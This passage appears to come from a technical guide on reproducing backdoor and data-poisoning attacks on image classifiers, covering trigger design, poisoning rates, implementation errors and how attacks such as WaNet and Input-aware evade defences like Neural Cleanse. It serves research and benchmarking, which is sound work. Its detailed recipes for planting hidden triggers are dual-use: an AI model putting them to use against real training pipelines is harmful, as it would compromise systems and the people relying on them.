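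Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the effect of size on two clean-label attacks, CLBD and HTBD, using CIFAR-10.

| Patch size in pixels | CLBD success | HTBD success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 86% | 20% |
| 5 by 5 | 97% | 33% |
| 8 by 8 | 100% | 69% |

The original CLBD paper used a 3 by 3 patch and the original HTBD paper an 8 by 8 one. CLBD leads by 17 percentage points at those sizes and by 66 points when both attacks use a 3 by 3 patch. The standard errors are 5 points or less, so chance can't explain a gap of that size, although the two attacks also ran on different networks.

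The image on the patch also affected the success rate. When the team gave CLBD the patch image from HTBD, resized to 3 by 3, success fell from 86% to 2%. A reproduction therefore needs the patch file itself, as matching the patch's size and position isn't enough. BadNets may be less sensitive to the choice of image, because it changes the labels, which strongly pushes the model to learn the patch, and because its patch is opaque, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues limit how far the CLBD patch may alter a pixel in the training images.

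For dirty-label patches, the most direct evidence is a 2023 study of trigger characteristics by Abad and colleagues, separate from the 2025 survey of defences. It varied these settings for BadNets:

- square size: 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width
- position: the four corners or the centre
- colour: black, white or a randomly chosen green
- poisoning rate: 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%
- dataset: MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet
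- network: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 or ResNet-152.

The team repeated each run five times and reported 11,120 backdoored models, including some for two other attacks. That total seems to count a green trigger on MNIST, which they write that they did not run because the images are greyscale. Without that trigger, the settings multiply out to 9,920 models.

Every run used transfer learning, in which most of a pretrained network stays frozen and training changes only the last part. The patches were also small. Scaled to an original CIFAR-10 image, the largest of the three sizes would be about 2.6 pixels wide, while the usual patch is a 3 by 3 square. A patch attack can easily fail at these sizes.

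In this range, trigger size affected attack success more than the poisoning rate did. For AlexNet on MNIST, attack success was about 10% with the two smaller squares and reached 80% in some runs with the largest. A score of 10% probably means the model has no backdoor, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class and would count as successes if the script includes every image. With a large square, changing the poisoning rate made little difference.

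On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smaller squares worked about equally well in any corner and worse in the centre. On Tiny ImageNet, triggers in the centre worked, while those in the corners usually scored around 0%. Abad and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the objects in Tiny ImageNet are less centred, but they did not test this. A preprocessing step that trims the edges of the images would also make corner triggers fail, so it is worth ruling out first if a reproduction shows the Tiny ImageNet pattern.

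No trigger colour or position was best in every setting. Black squares in the corners of MNIST images did poorly because the background is already black. On CIFAR-10, with a 4% square and a 0.5% poisoning rate, the attack success rate on GoogLeNet rose from about 10% with a black square in the top right to almost 90% with a white one in the bottom left. That comparison changes both colour and position, but white also beat black when both were in the top right.

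VGG was usually the easiest architecture to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. When the team retrained only AlexNet's last layer, the attack success rate was near 0%, and the backdoor began to work only when they retrained more layers. The paper is inconsistent about which layers these were. One passage describes retraining only the final classifier, but another describes unfreezing the feature extractor as well. Anyone repeating the AlexNet runs would have to check the code to see which is right.

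The study concludes that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch. Its evidence is indirect, since it comes from unfreezing parts of AlexNet and no run started from random weights. But the conclusion fits the results of Tajalli and colleagues, whose BadNets attacks on networks trained from scratch succeeded at a very low poisoning rate. A low BadNets score is therefore much less surprising in transfer learning, and with a small patch, than in the standard CIFAR-10 setting.

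### Blended images

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, designed the Blended attack for face recognition. In symbols, the blending rule described earlier is:

x' = (1 − α)x + αt

Here x is the original pixel value, t the overlay's value and α the opacity. Suppose a pixel's red value is 80 and the overlay's is 230. The table shows the correct result at two opacities and the results of three plausible coding mistakes.

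| Version | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, α = 0.1 | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 230 | 95 |
| Correct, α = 0.2 | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 230 | 110 |
| Weights swapped, α = 0.1 | 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 230 | 215 |
| Overlay added without dimming the image, α = 0.1 | 80 + 0.1 × 230 | 103 |
| Image on a scale of 0 to 1, overlay on 0 to 255, α = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.314 + 0.1 × 230 | 23.3, which clipping turns into 1 (white) |

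Some of these mistakes make the attack look better. If the weights are swapped, the overlay nearly hides the photograph, so the model learns the overlay immediately and attack success approaches 100%. Anyone who checked only that score would think the reproduction was very good, but the error is obvious from a few poisoned images.

In the correct version at α = 0.1, the pixel rises by 15, a tenth of the difference between 230 and 80. A pixel already at 230 would not change. Because the change depends on the image underneath, subtracting a clean image from its poisoned version does not recover the overlay. If the opacity is known, solving the formula for t recovers a missing overlay from published poisoned images. In this example, (95 − 0.9 × 80) / 0.1 = 230. Rounding to whole numbers adds an error of up to 5 levels at α = 0.1, which averaging over many images will reduce.

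Chen and colleagues used both a Hello Kitty cartoon and a random pattern with each pixel value drawn uniformly from 0 to 255, so "blended" doesn't identify one trigger. Redrawing the random pattern with a new seed also gives a different trigger. They found that the random pattern could be stronger than the cartoon before people noticed it.

Resizing can greatly weaken a random pattern. Its pixel values have a standard deviation of about 74, so at α = 0.1 the pattern's contribution varies by about 7 brightness levels. Shrinking the pattern from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 by averaging each 7 by 7 block cuts the deviation to about 11. The contribution then varies by only about 1 level, and rounding removes much of what is left. A cartoon with large areas of flat colour loses little from the same averaging. Storing the overlay at its final size avoids the problem and preserves the square crop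 the code used.

The original blended-image attack uses a lower trigger opacity α for poisoned training images than for triggered test images. The attacker wants the trigger to be hard to notice if someone inspects the training data, but can raise α at test time, because attack success rose with opacity. A reproduction that uses the training value for both will probably report a lower success rate, even if everything else is right.

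The trigger can be much fainter in training than at test time. In one variant of the attack, Chen and colleagues blended a pair of sunglasses into the training faces at α = 0.2, then tested with fully opaque ones to simulate an attacker wearing them. With 57 poisoned images, the attack success rate exceeded 90%. This variant applies the blending formula only to the pixels that the glasses cover. At α = 1, the result is an ordinary opaque patch, so a single function with a separate opacity for each pixel can produce both Blended and BadNets triggers.

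The original experiment also differed from current practice. It added poisoned faces to a training set of about 600,000 images instead of replacing existing ones, but took those faces from a separate pool, so the training set contained no clean copies of them. With the full-image overlay, 115 poisoned images (about 0.02% of the training set) were enough for a success rate above 80%.

The original success rates also follow a stricter rule than most current ones. A triggered face counted as a success only if the model gave the target person a probability above 0.85. A face at 0.80 counted as "not sure", but a script that takes the top class would count it as a success. Applying the top-class rule to the same model could raise the score but not lower it.

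The original team also tested images blended with a wrong overlay, which should not activate the backdoor, and this check is still worth repeating. If a different overlay at the same opacity works equally well, the model has probably learned to react to hazy, low-contrast images in general.

Tajalli and colleagues used BackdoorBench code to run BadNets and Blended on four datasets, including Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the attack success rates for ResNet18.

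| Attack and poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 5% | 100% | 100% | 99.97% | 100% |
| BadNets, 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Blended, 5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Blended, 0.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% | 84.2% | 73.5% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, almost any working implementation should come close to 100%, so matching these figures is weak evidence that the details are right. The 0.3% rate is a more sensitive test. The low Imagenette figures may be partly due to the dataset's small size, since 0.3% of its roughly 9,500 training images is only 28.

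For CIFAR-10 at 5%, the team also trained both attacks with four more random seeds, and attack success varied by less than half a percentage point. A reproduction that reaches only 90% at that rate almost certainly uses a different setting. A similar shortfall at 0.3% is less conclusive because each figure there comes from a single run. Anyone comparing a Blended result with the table needs the opacity and patch details, which are in the study's supplementary material.

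### Trojan patches

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Trojan attack, which later work often calls TrojanNN. In this three-stage attack, the attacker starts with a trained model and computes the trigger from it.

1. **Making the patch.** The attacker chooses the patch's shape and location, and picks one or more neurons in an inner layer of the model. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels inside the patch, step by step, until those neurons respond strongly. A neuron's value might rise from 0.1 to 10.
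2. **Reconstructing training data.** The attacker does not have the original training images. For each class, they optimise an input until the model assigns it to that class with high confidence, and use the results in place of real images.
3. **Retraining.** The attacker retrains the model on two versions of the reconstructed images. Those with the patch get the target label, and those without it keep their own label, which helps to preserve clean accuracy.

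The first stage is needed because retraining with an arbitrary patch tends to fail. A model originally trained to recognise person A will probably still recognise A when the patch is on the photograph, because the changes from retraining are too small to override the existing weights. If the patch already strongly activates particular neurons, retraining can link that activation to the target class.

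To repeat the attack, an experimenter needs the starting checkpoint, the layer and neurons, the patch's shape, position and transparency, the reconstructed images and the retraining settings. The checkpoint matters most because another training run of the same architecture will have different neurons, and optimising against them produces a different patch.

The repository from Liu and colleagues contains original and trojaned models, triggers and datasets, so readers can test the published models without redoing the optimisation. The code requires Python 2.7, Caffe and Theano, which are all long out of date, but moving the files to a current library can break the trigger. Caffe models commonly take colour channels in the order blue, green, red, and loading such a patch as red, green, blue swaps its red and blue channels. The patch will still look plausible, but it may no longer activate the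 neurons it was made for.

Patch size is ambiguous here as well. Abad and colleagues list the Trojan sizes as 4%, 7% and 10%. On an image 32 pixels wide, 4% of the width is about 1 pixel, while a square covering 4% of the area is about 6 pixels wide.

### Two experiments called Trojan

A codebase can also offer a "Trojan" attack that skips all of these stages and follows the BadNets procedure with a more elaborate trigger image. The code loads a finished patch from a file, puts it on real training images, changes their labels to the target class and trains a new network.

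| | Original Trojan attack | Ready-made Trojan patch |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker starts with | A trained model | The training images |
| The patch comes from | Optimisation against that model | A saved file |
| Images used to plant the backdoor | Reconstructed | Real |
| Training | Retrains the existing model | Trains a new model on poisoned data |
| Poisoning rate of the real training set | None | A chosen percentage |
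| Baseline for clean accuracy | The same model before the attack | A separate model trained on clean data |

Optimising the patch serves no purpose in the second experiment, because the patch was made to excite certain neurons in one model, and a network that starts from random weights has no corresponding neurons. The new model learns the patch because the patch predicts the label, just as it would learn a white square. A colourful, high-contrast patch may be easy to learn, but that doesn't show whether the original attack works.

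The two versions also test defences differently. When the attacker has put the ready-made patch on 5% of the training images, a defence that searches the training set for suspicious images can find the patched ones. In the original attack described by Liu and colleagues, the real training set is clean, and the attacker tampers with the model afterwards. Such a defence could therefore score perfectly against the ready-made patch and be useless against the original attack.

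Wu and colleagues classify TrojanNN as training-controlled, which fits the original attack. Under the same classification, stamping a saved patch on training data would be a data-poisoning attack. A results table labelled only "Trojan" does not show which attack the experiment used, but the code usually does. If the code loads a saved trigger and poisons the data without first loading a trained model, the experiment used the saved patch. A stated poisoning rate for the real training set also suggests this.

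In the original attack, the chosen neurons should respond strongly to ordinary photographs with the patch added, even before retraining. If they don't, the patch or the preprocessing is wrong. If they do, but the retrained model still classifies patched images correctly, the retraining was too weak. A sharp fall in clean accuracy suggests that the reconstructed images were poor substitutes for real ones. With a ready-made patch, the mistakes are the same as for BadNets.

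An optimised patch can mislead some models by itself, so both versions benefit from a test on a model without the backdoor. For the original attack, this is the starting model, and for the ready-made patch it is a network trained on clean data. The experimenter should put the patch on the test images and count how many the clean model assigns to the target class. If the clean model already assigns 30% of them to that class, an attack success rate of 95% overstates what the backdoor added.

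## Recreating sample-specific triggers

The attacker computes a sample-specific trigger separately for each image, including test images that did not exist during training, so repeating the attack requires the function that computes the trigger, not just a saved patch or overlay. In SSBA, Input-aware and WaNet, that function depends on a training run or a random draw. Following the published procedure again therefore produces a different function, but the classifier has only learned to respond to the first one. The experimenter has to save the original function with the classifier and load it again for testing.

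| Attack | Source of the trigger | Attacker controls | Files to keep with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSBA | A trained encoder hides a text string in the image | Data | Encoder weights, the string, the image size |
| Input-aware | Two trained generators choose a pattern and where it goes | Data and training | Weights of both generators |
| WaNet | A smooth field of tiny displacements bends the image | Data and training | The field |

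### SSBA: a hidden string

SSBA, also known as ISSBA, is based on steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses an encoder network that takes a clean image and a short string and returns almost the same image with the string hidden in faint noise. The noise depends on the image, so the same string produces a different pattern on each one. The attacker poisons the dataset by encoding some of the training images and changing their labels to the target class before handing it over.

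The attacker first trains the encoder on clean images, together with a decoder that learns to read the string back. Training minimises a weighted sum of four errors:

- the size of the pixel changes (weight 2.0)
- the perceptual difference, as another neural network measures it (1.5)
- the score from a critic network, which also penalises visible distortion (0.5)
- mistakes in the recovered string (1.5).

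Training for 140,000 steps of 16 images each took 7 hours 35 minutes on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and 3 hours 40 minutes on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces. Retraining with the same settings but another seed would give different weights and therefore different noise. The attack uses only the encoder, but the decoder is worth keeping to check saved images. If it can't read the string from one, the file is damaged or came from another encoder.

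The attacker chooses the string that the encoder embeds. It can be the name of the target class, its number or a random character, so "SSBA with target class 0" does not identify the trigger. Even the correct encoder produces the wrong noise if it is given a different string.

Image size is another difficulty. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on images of 224 by 224 pixels. They found that poisoning the ImageNet subset with an encoder trained on faces gave 99.4% attack success, and that an ImageNet encoder worked equally well on faces, provided the images were the same size. Each run used the same encoder for training and testing, so the result doesn't show that an experimenter can switch encoders between the two. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so any SSBA result on CIFAR-10 involves either an encoder trained for small images or some resizing, and the original paper specifies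 neither.

Many experimenters download the encoded images that BackdoorBench provides instead of running the encoder themselves. These files fix the encoder, string and size, so everyone who uses them gets identical triggers. But they can't be used to add triggers to new images, such as photographs from another dataset. The encoded images must also be in the same order as the user's copy of the clean dataset. Otherwise, the test code may look up the wrong true labels and exclude the wrong images from the attack success rate.

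Subtracting each clean image from the encoded image with the same number will expose this error, because two unrelated photographs differ by far more than an image and its encoded version. In the ImageNet experiment, the reported peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.2 decibels, a measure of image quality, corresponds to a typical change of about 11 brightness levels per pixel. "Invisible" is a claim about human perception, and some pixels change much more than this. The largest change in each image averaged 83 levels, compared with 23 for the blended trigger in the same study.

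Li and colleagues also tested whether a trigger made for one image works on another. They added the noise made for a randomly chosen test image to a different one. On ImageNet, attack success fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, but on faces it fell only from 100% to 98.1%. They suggest that faces share most of their features, which would make the learned trigger more general. A bug that pairs images with the wrong noise would therefore be obvious on ImageNet but easy to miss on faces.

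### Input-aware: a generator trained with the classifier

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, wanted each trigger to work only on its own image. They split the trigger into a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

x' = (1 − m)x + mp

One generator computes the mask from the image and another computes the pattern. The attacker first trains the mask generator for 25 epochs and freezes it, then trains the pattern generator and the classifier together for about 600 epochs. Because the pattern generator and the classifier each affect what the other learns, the attacker must control the training.

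During joint training, the code randomly assigns each image to one of three modes, with a new selection each epoch. In the attack mode (10% of images), the image gets a trigger computed from itself and the target label. In the cross-trigger mode (also 10%), it gets a trigger computed from a different image and keeps its true label. The remaining 80% stay clean. On CIFAR-10, this gives about 5,000 attack images and 5,000 cross-trigger images per epoch. The cross-trigger images are cover samples that train the classifier not to respond to a trigger that doesn't match the image.

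The loss also includes a diversity term, which divides the difference between two images by the difference between their patterns. This ratio is large when the generator gives different images nearly the same pattern. Removing the diversity term has a very different effect on CIFAR-10 from removing the cross-trigger mode, though the two are easy to confuse.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Cross-trigger accuracy |
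|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| Without the cross-trigger mode | About the same | About the same | About 10% |
| Without the diversity term | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Without the diversity term, the generator produces the same pattern for every image. The classifier is then trained on that pattern with the target label in attack mode and with true labels in cross-trigger mode, so it fails to learn anything. That failure is obvious. Without the cross-trigger mode, however, clean accuracy and attack success rate look perfect even though any image's trigger now works on any other image. If both parts are removed, the attack behaves like BadNets.

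Omitting the cross-trigger mode can change the result of testing a defence. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class, and it flags a class whose patch is abnormally small. The model trained without the cross-trigger mode had an anomaly score of 9.43, where a score above 2 indicates a backdoor. The complete model passed. A reproduction of the Input-aware attack should therefore report cross-trigger accuracy alongside clean accuracy and attack success.

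The paper does not fully specify the attack's settings. In the main text, the learning rate is cut every 100 epochs, but in the appendix the pattern generator's first cut comes at epoch 200. The paper also gives no target size for the mask. TrojanVision, the image-classification part of the TrojanZoo code, has a default mask density of 0.032 and a weight of 100 on another loss term. If density means the average share of the image under the mask, 0.032 is about 33 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9 for the usual white square. Implementations of the same attack with different densities would therefore have triggers of different sizes.

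Testing the backdoor requires saving both generators along with the classifier, because the triggers can't be computed without them. The generators also need to be in evaluation mode during testing. In training mode, their batch normalisation layers rescale values using the other images in the batch, so an image's trigger changes depending on which images are batched with it.

### WaNet: a sampled warp

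WaNet adds no pattern to the image. It shifts the image's own pixels very slightly, as if the picture were printed on a rubber sheet. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, create the warping field in four steps:

1. Draw random numbers between −1 and 1 for a grid of k by k control points, two numbers per point (one horizontal, one vertical).
2. Divide them by their mean absolute value and multiply by a strength s.
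3. Enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image, which gives every pixel its own displacement.
4. Clip the displacements so that no pixel takes its value from outside the image.

With k = 4 and s = 0.5, the whole trigger comes from 32 random numbers, and the control points move by half a pixel on average along each axis. The values of k and s determine how smooth and how strong the warp is, but they aren't enough to recreate the exact warp.

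Unit errors can occur in the last stage, resampling the image, because PyTorch's `grid_sample` function expects coordinates from −1 to 1, not pixels. Adding 0.5 directly to those coordinates would move a pixel by a quarter of the image's width, or 8 pixels on CIFAR-10, which is easy to see. An incorrect `align_corners` setting is harder to notice. This option determines whether −1 and 1 refer to the centres of the outermost pixels or to their outer edges, and its default changed in PyTorch 1.3. The wrong setting stretches the sampling grid by half a pixel at the borders, which is as much as WaNet's control points move on average. If the training and test images are created with PyTorch versions that have different defaults, their triggers won't match, even with the same saved field.

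WaNet is also a training-controlled attack with three modes. In each epoch, about 10% of the images get the warp and the target label. Another 20% are cover samples, which get the warp plus a random displacement at every pixel and keep their true labels. The other 70% stay clean. On CIFAR-10, that means about 5,000 attack images and 10,000 cover samples per epoch.

The paper's formula for the extra displacement draws values uniformly from −1 to 1, but its text describes them as Gaussian noise. A standard Gaussian has about 1.7 times the standard deviation of that uniform distribution, so an implementation based on the text would distort the cover samples more. In both versions, the extra displacement is drawn independently for each pixel, so cover samples look slightly rough, whereas attack images are warped smoothly.

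When Nguyen and Tran trained without cover samples, clean accuracy and attack success stayed similar, but Neural Cleanse found the backdoor. The small patch it reconstructed was a set of scattered dots, which suggests that the model had learned pixel-level traces of the resampling instead of the warp. With cover samples, the CIFAR-10 model reached 94.15% clean accuracy and 99.55% attack success, and it classified 93.55% of cover-style test images correctly. Leaving out the cover samples is therefore another error that doesn't show up in the attack success rate, and someone could easily mistake its effect for an improvement in Neural Cleanse.

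VinAI Research's *WaNet* repository contains the original training and evaluation code and the checkpoints from the paper. Before relying on any WaNet checkpoint, an experimenter should confirm that it includes the warping field, either as a 4 by 4 grid or at full image size. If the field is missing but some pairs of clean and warped images are available, an experimenter should be able to recover it by searching for the 32 grid values that best reproduce the warped images from the clean ones. A single CIFAR-10 image provides 3,072 pixel values to fit.

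### Is WaNet sample-specific?

WaNet uses the same warping field for every image, in training and at test time. The pixel changes still differ between images, because shifting the pixels of a frog and a truck by the same distances changes their values differently. Wu and colleagues mark WaNet as sample-specific in one column of their table of attacks and as "static" in another. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, call it "dynamic", which they define as having a trigger that depends on the image.

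Li and colleagues define a sample-specific attack as one in which any two poisoned images contain different triggers. They give Blended as an example of an attack that is not sample-specific, even though its pixel changes depend on the image underneath, because they treat the overlay itself as the trigger. By the same reasoning, WaNet is not sample-specific either, because its trigger is the warping field, which is the same for every image. Both attacks would qualify if "trigger" meant the pixel changes.

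Treating WaNet's trigger as its fixed displacement field, rather than the pixel changes the field produces, is more consistent and more useful to someone repeating the attack. They need only one small array, which works on any image of the right size, and no network to run. The pixel changes still matter for defences. A defence that looks for a pixel pattern common to all triggered images will probably miss WaNet, but one that looks for a common transformation could find it. No single displacement field or overlay reproduces the triggers of SSBA or Input-aware. A paper that reports average results against "sample-specific attacks" should list the attacks, since including WaNet could change the average.

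### Turning training-controlled attacks into fixed datasets

Benchmarks are easier to run when every attack produces a poisoned dataset. SSBA fits this format without loss because it was designed as a data poisoning attack. Encoding images during training would be impractical. At the reported 0.2 seconds per image, encoding 5,000 images again in each of 100 epochs would take about 28 hours.

An experimenter can also turn WaNet into a fixed dataset by saving 5,000 warped images with the target label and 10,000 cover samples with their true labels, then training on them as usual. The original attack gives each cover sample new random displacements every time it comes up, but the fixed version keeps one set throughout training, so the model could memorise those 10,000 images instead of learning to tell the exact warp from a disturbed one. Attack success would probably stay high, as it did without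 any cover samples. Resistance to Neural Cleanse is more likely to suffer, and anyone building a benchmark would have to measure it before presenting the fixed version as WaNet.

The Input-aware attack loses more when reduced to a fixed dataset, because its pattern generator learns from the classifier's errors and can't be used to poison data until their joint training is complete. An experimenter could then freeze the generator, create attack images and cross-trigger images, and train a new classifier on them. This would test whether the patterns transfer to a network they weren't developed with, which is reasonable but differs from the original paper's experiment. A fixed dataset that omits the cross-trigger images also loses the attack's main feature.

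As with the ready-made Trojan patch, conversion also lets the defender search the training data, which the victim of the original attack never sees. A fixed WaNet dataset contains 15,000 altered images to find. Nguyen and Tran tested one dataset-cleaning method, spectral signatures, which looks for poisoned images that stand out in the model's internal features. Using 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, they found that the two groups overlapped completely. They described this test as outside their threat model, and a benchmark that scores dataset-cleaning defences against WaNet should include the same caveat.

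Benchmarks do not always make the attacker's role clear. *Poison Ink* (2021) introduced an attack that places its trigger along structures in the image, such as edges, so the trigger's shape depends on the image. BackdoorBench (Wu et al.) lists Poison Ink among the data-poisoning attacks in its text but marks it as training-controlled in its table of implemented attacks. These labels imply different experiments. Anyone comparing the benchmark's score with the original result should check in the code which networks it trains, in what order, and whether the classifier's weights change while the trigger is still being learned.

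### When the trigger and the model no longer match

These attacks most often break because someone regenerates the trigger function. A test script might draw a new WaNet warping field each time it starts, or load an SSBA encoder from a later training run. The warped or encoded images look right and clean accuracy is normal, but attack success is low. BackdoorBench generates triggers in a separate step, even for BadNets, which is convenient but lets users replace a trigger file without retraining the model that depends on it.

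The stability test in the WaNet paper is consistent with this. Eight models, each with its own random field, averaged 99.40% attack success on CIFAR-10, but each was tested only with the field it was trained on. It is less certain how a WaNet model reacts to a completely new smooth field, because the paper's cover-style test disturbs the original field instead of drawing another. An experimenter can find out by warping clean test images with several new fields and counting how many the model assigns to the target class. If the count is high, the model responds to warping in general, and a high attack success rate would not show that the experimenter had used the right field.

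Resizing causes a less obvious mismatch. If someone warps photographs at 224 by 224 pixels with s = 0.5 and then shrinks them to 32 by 32 for the classifier, the half-pixel displacements shrink to about 0.07 of a pixel, and the trigger will hardly affect a model trained on images warped at 32 by 32. The size at which the warp is applied matters more than the resizing itself. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, 96% still activated the backdoor, presumably because the warp kept its proportions when the photographs were resized to the model's input size.

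SSBA's trigger is added noise, so shrinking an encoded image weakens the trigger, as with Blended's random pattern. Resizing the clean image to its final size before encoding it is safest. If the encoder accepts only larger images, the training and test images need to be shrunk with exactly the same method.

| Fault | Success on triggered images saved from the original run | Success on newly triggered images | How to confirm it |
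|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerated field, encoder or generator | High | Usually low | Trigger the same clean image with the old and new functions and compare the results |
| Cover samples left out | High | High | Measure accuracy on cross-trigger or cover-style images |
| Generators left in training mode | High | Changes with the batch | Trigger one image in two different batches |
| Image resized after the trigger was added | High | Low or uneven | Measure the change from the clean image at the final size |

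WaNet can be weak even when everything is right, so a low score does not prove that the files are mismatched. Tajalli and colleagues, for example, got only 61.0% on Imagenette at a 0.3% poisoning rate. Storing ten clean test images with their triggered versions makes it possible to check for a mismatch without any training. If the reloaded function reproduces the stored triggered images from the clean ones, exactly or with only rounding differences, the trigger is correct and the low score has another cause.

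## Recreating clean-label attacks

Clean-label attacks keep the correct labels, so learning the trigger does little to reduce the model's training loss. If the trigger is a white square on a photo of an airplane, the model can predict "airplane" from the airplane alone.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) tested a simple clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 by putting a BadNets patch on target-class images only. Even with the patch on 25% of the class (1,250 images), attack success exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. About 75 patched images were enough for a strong attack when they came from other classes and were relabelled as the target class.

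Attackers accept this handicap because wrong labels are easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which had been poisoned and relabelled. The 300 images that fitted their labels worst included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

Clean-label attacks therefore need another way to make the model use the trigger, and three well-known ones do it differently.

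| | Label-consistent | SIG | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the model uses the trigger | The object is harder to recognise | A simple signal covers a large share of the class | The pattern already resembles the target class to a network |
| Surrogate model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limit on the change to training images | 300 in total (Euclidean distance), plus the patch | 20 brightness levels per pixel on traffic signs | 16 levels per pixel in a 2026 test on CIFAR-10 |
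| Files to keep | Perturbed images and patch | Formula, strength, frequency and direction | The optimised pattern |

A surrogate is a model that the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's.

All three attacks fail if a script written for BadNets is reused with only the relabelling removed, because it still draws images from all ten classes. About 90% of the triggered images then come from other classes and keep their true labels. They act as cover samples, and the model learns that the trigger does not predict the target class. Checking that every image in the poison index belongs to the target class rules out this mistake.

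### Label-consistent: a harder object

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the label-consistent attack under the name CLBD. Turner and colleagues published two ways of perturbing the images before adding the patch.

The more effective one uses adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a model to misclassify them. Given an image x with label y, the attacker looks for

x_adv = the x' that maximises L(x', y), subject to ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

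Here L is the surrogate's loss and ε limits the total change. The search takes 100 small steps of size 1.5ε/100, each in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds ε. The surrogate was trained to resist adversarial examples, because large changes computed against such a model look more like features of a real class.

The published limit on the perturbation is ε = 300, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixels from 0 to 255. This allows a change of about 5.4 levels per value if it is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. For pixels from 0 to 1, the same limit is 1.18. Leaving it at 300 in code that uses the smaller scale removes the limit, since two such images can differ by at most about 55. The perturbed airplanes might then no longer look like airplanes, and a high attack success rate would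 hide the mistake.

The other method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces images from short lists of numbers called latent codes. The attacker finds a code z₁ that approximately reproduces the target-class image and a code z₂ for an image from another class, then generates an image from a mixture of the two:

x = G(τz₁ + (1 − τ)z₂)

Turner and colleagues chose τ = 0.2, which gives 80% of the weight to the wrong class if the formula is applied as printed. Their example images follow the opposite convention, with τ = 0 as the reconstructed original, so the intended mixture is 80% target class. Coding the printed formula would produce images that look mostly like the wrong class, which amounts to a dirty-label attack.

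The GAN version was weaker, possibly because its images are blurry. A model can learn to use the patch when an image has few other clear features, but ignore it in a sharp test photograph. An experiment with random noise supports this explanation. Adding a little noise to the poisoned images usually strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it.

With a fully visible patch and no augmentation, the adversarial version achieved more than 50% success for half of the target classes using 75 poisoned images. When Turner and colleagues added random flips and crops, a patch in one corner became almost useless, which probably explains much of CLBD's collapse under augmentation in the tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Turner and colleagues fixed this by putting the patch in all four corners, mirrored so that a flip leaves the arrangement unchanged. At least one patch also stays whole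 whichever way a small crop shifts the image. With four patches, augmentation increased attack success.

The perturbation belongs only on the training images, and test images get only the patch. If a script perturbed the test images too, its results would mix the effect of the backdoor with that of an ordinary adversarial attack.

The perturbed images also depend on the surrogate. In a test of a less informed attacker, the surrogate had a different architecture (VGG) and was trained on 50,000 images from another dataset, CINIC-10. The attack became weaker but still worked clearly better than the plain patch. Sharing the perturbed images avoids this source of variation. For a whole CIFAR-10 class they are only about 15 megabytes uncompressed, but each target class needs its own file.

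Saving the perturbed images without the patch as well makes it possible to check whether the perturbation was strong enough. In the original experiments, the model fitted the poisoned images well, but its loss on the same images without the patch stayed high throughout training. If a reproduction has low loss on both versions, the perturbation was too weak and the model could fit the images without using the patch.

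### SIG: a wave across the image

SIG leaves the object recognisable and needs no surrogate. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add a fixed signal to a share of the target class. For traffic signs, the signal is a sine wave:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

Here i is the pixel's row, j its column, m the image width, f the number of waves across the image and Δ the strength. The published values are f = 6 and Δ = 20, with the same signal in all three colour channels. On an image 32 pixels wide, each wave is 5.3 pixels long and changes the brightness by up to 20 levels in either direction.

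Barni and colleagues call the signal horizontal because it varies from left to right, but the stripes it creates are vertical. An implementation that uses the row number instead of the column number produces horizontal stripes. This is harmless if the training and test code both do it, but a model trained on one version may not respond to the other. The negative half of the wave can also make pixel values wrap around in unsigned 8-bit arithmetic. Subtracting 20 from a pixel of 5 gives 241, so dark areas fill with bright specks unless the code uses signed integers or floating point and then clips the result to between 0 and 255.

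The original study used 16 classes of traffic signs and the MNIST digits, not CIFAR-10. Its signal for MNIST was a ramp, v = jΔ/m, which brightens the image gradually from left to right. The ramp suits digits because their background is almost uniformly dark, but the network had difficulty detecting it in traffic signs. A CIFAR-10 experiment labelled "SIG" is therefore an adaptation and should report the signal's strength and frequency, even when they match the traffic-sign values.

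SIG makes up for its simplicity by poisoning many images of the target class. On MNIST, success fell rapidly when less than 20% of the target digit's images carried the signal. If too many images carry it, the network may come to rely on the signal and stop learning what the class looks like. Barni and colleagues want the signal to be sufficient, but not necessary, for the network to predict the target class.

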